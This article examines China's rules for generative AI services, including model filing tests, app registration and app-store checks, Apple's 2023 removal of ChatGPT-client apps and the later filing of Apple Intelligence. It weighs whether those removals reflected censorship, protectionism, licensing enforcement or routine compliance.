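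In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, that set out the tests a model has to pass. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Its assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. They also check a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of the sample must be acceptable.

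In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer and no more than 5% of a second set. The second set includes questions about China's political system, culture, history and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot decline everything political.

Officials also ran their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC was putting batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects, to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of one AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months.

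The 2024 document also required providers that build on another company's foundation model to use one already on file with the regulators. OpenAI is not known to have filed any model in China, so a ChatGPT client could not meet this condition.

### Registration, a lawful route for similar apps

An app that runs on a filed model can use a lighter procedure called generative AI registration, which local cyberspace offices handle. The CAC's latest notice on the system, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), describes registration as the route for apps and functions that call a filed model directly, through an API or otherwise.

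A developer who forwards users' questions to Alibaba's Qwen model and shows the replies runs technically the same kind of business as the ChatGPT clients that forwarded questions to OpenAI in early 2023. But Alibaba, unlike OpenAI, has put its model through the filing and can be held to account in China.

Registration has grown faster than filing. By the end of June 2025, companies had filed 439 services with the CAC and registered 233 apps or functions with local offices, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 filed and 955 registered. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 apps and functions, and the CAC added 133 services to its list.

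The CAC also requires apps already on the market to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on the product page. App stores can now check that number against a published list. In August 2023, the only list available to Apple covered 41 algorithms.

App stores gained another duty on 1 September 2025, when China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect. Article 7 requires a store reviewing an app to ask the developer whether the app offers AI-generated content. If it does, the store must check the developer's material on how the app labels that content. These checks are in addition to those under Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

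OpenCat does not seem to have taken the new route, and there is no known report of its return to the China App Store. It stayed on sale abroad, and its developers added the paid "cloud AI" service for users without their own key. To return lawfully, they would probably have to offer mainland users a version built on a filed model, which would have little in common with the app Apple removed. They would probably also have to register it and obtain an ICP filing through a company in China.

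### Apple's own AI service

Apple had to go through the same system with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services running on phones had completed the procedure. 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reproduces the notice, which names only Apple's service in the text and gives the full list in an attached image. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) names the other companies as Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia, and adds that these were the first models made specifically for smartphones that the CAC had cleared. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) lists ZTE instead of Nubia, a ZTE brand.

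The Chinese notice calls this a filing, though English-language reports mostly call it a registration. Apple therefore went through the more demanding procedure rather than the one for apps that use a model that has already been filed. The applicant was a local subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026).

It is not entirely clear whose model the service uses. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters in August that Apple had trained its own large language model for China with Alibaba's support. The story, carried by AsiaOne as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026), adds that Apple would also incorporate Qwen and technology from Baidu, and that the division of work between the models was unclear. Apple and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. A person familiar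 with the project told the *Beijing News* that Baidu had focused on an AI search function for images and text.

Alibaba confirmed its part on 31 October, when it announced that Chinese users would be able to use Qwen through Siri, Apple's writing tools and its image recognition feature. Users can decide whether to turn Qwen on and what to share with it, and Alibaba said it would not train its models on their requests, according to 闫 (2026), *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership*. Apple has not publicly confirmed that it trained a separate Chinese model, though filing in its own name would fit that account.

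Reuters also wrote that the arrangement would make Apple the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer a proprietary AI model in China. Samsung, a South Korean company, was on the same list on the same day, so Apple was not the first foreign company to get an AI service through the filing. The narrower claim about a proprietary model could still be true if Samsung's service in China runs on other companies' models, but this is not clear from the reports on the July list.

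The service had not launched publicly by the start of December 2026. Earlier in the year, some owners of mainland iPhones had found they could switch it on. City News Service reported that Apple called this a software glitch, fixed it quickly and said the launch would depend on regulatory approval. After the filing, Apple opened some features to developers in China on 4 November in a test version of iOS 27.3. These included live translation, writing tools and photo editing, but not the newer version of Siri that Apple had presented that summer, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026). Five days later, officials in Shanghai announced that Apple had extended the filing to iPads and MacBooks. Apple released a third test version on 1 December and still planned the public release for that month (新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026)).

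### Was it censorship?

Article 19, a free-expression organisation, and Human Rights Watch see China's controls on chatbots as an extension of its internet censorship. Much of the system supports this view. China blocks ChatGPT, the Interim Measures ban whole categories of political content, and a model must refuse certain questions to pass the filing tests. The executive who spoke to Nikkei in February 2023 described the same pressure from a company's side, saying that a platform would be held responsible for whatever ChatGPT said.

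This reading is weaker as an account of what happened on 1 August 2023. Apple's notice to OpenCat was mostly about permits and did not cite any forbidden answer from the app. Spark is also hard to explain this way, because iFlytek had strong reasons to filter its own model.

On 19 April 2024 Apple removed Meta's WhatsApp and Threads from the China App Store. It cited the CAC's national security order and said it had to follow local law "even when we disagree". Signal and Telegram also disappeared, according to firms that track app stores. Apple's statement did not mention a permit that Meta could have applied for. When it removed the AI apps, Apple had told developers to get advice on compliance, which implied that some of those apps could return.

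But a licence can also serve censorship. Once a model has to pass political tests before release, officials need not object to particular answers, and can have an app removed on purely procedural grounds if it has skipped the tests. The published tests came half a year after the removals, however, so they show where the system was heading but not what officials wanted that summer.

### Did it protect Chinese companies?

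The timing looks suspicious because a month after Apple removed about a hundred apps, many of them presumably relying on OpenAI, Baidu's chatbot was at the top of the same store. The later requirement to build on a filed model sent developers towards Chinese suppliers. Even Apple, which pairs its own technology with ChatGPT in the United States, turned to Alibaba and Baidu in China.

Spark's removal counts against explaining the episode as simple protectionism, since Apple removed a leading Chinese company's product along with the ChatGPT clients, though Spark was gone for only about a day. Tencent had also shut down Chinese imitations of ChatGPT, and ChatYuan, a Chinese chatbot, lasted six days. OpenAI was hardly a competitor being forced out, since it had never offered ChatGPT in China.

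The July 2026 list can be read as evidence for or against the view that regulators favoured Chinese companies. Chinese and foreign brands completed their filings on the same day, and Ding Shaojiang, an industry analyst, told the *Beijing News* that this showed regulators treated them alike. But Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had confirmed the partnership with Apple 17 months earlier, in February 2025, and in the meantime Huawei and other Chinese phone makers were already selling phones with AI features. Reuters attributes the delay to Apple's work to adapt its features to Chinese regulations. Chinese companies clearly benefited from the rules, but that does not establish that officials ordered the 2023 removals to help them, and no known document or statement by a named official confirms it.

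### Licensing through app stores

A third reading, and the one that fits the documents most closely, is that China was enforcing permit requirements through the companies that control distribution. Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions made app stores check the paperwork, and Apple's notice was largely about permits. The VPN removals of 2017 and the games removals of 2020 worked the same way. Regulators have since relied on stores even more, through the ICP filing and labelling rules. This method is efficient because officials can deal with one company instead of tracking down a hundred developers, some of them abroad.

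The licensing explanation fits the permit itself poorly. In 2020, games publishers knew which number they had to submit and by when. In August 2023, a chatbot developer could not have obtained a generative AI service filing, because no chatbot had publicly completed one, and Apple did not say which MIIT licence it meant. ERNIE Bot also stayed in the store before its general release, while Spark was removed even though its model was on the CAC's list.

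This account of the method also leaves open why China wanted the permits. It is consistent with the aim being censorship or help for Baidu.

### Routine compliance by Apple

The removals could have been routine for Apple. The company reused wording from its VPN notices, and in a typical year it removes more than a thousand apps from the China App Store at the authorities' request. It has been equally cautious with its own product, Apple Intelligence, which stayed off mainland iPhones for about two years while the company waited for approval. Analysts cited the missing features as one reason for weak sales in China, according to the Reuters story.

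The claim that the removal was routine is doubtful. Apple had been legally obliged to check deep synthesis apps since January 2023, yet it let OpenCat and many others into the store and then removed them in a single morning in August. It also began asking for ICP filings years after its Chinese competitors. Apple seems to apply Chinese rules late and all at once, probably when officials press it to, so developers cannot tell from the China App Store which rules it is about to enforce.

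It is also impossible to say how far Apple merely complied, because that would require comparing the order with the list of apps Apple removed, and neither is public. If officials named only a category of apps, Apple's staff chose which apps to remove.
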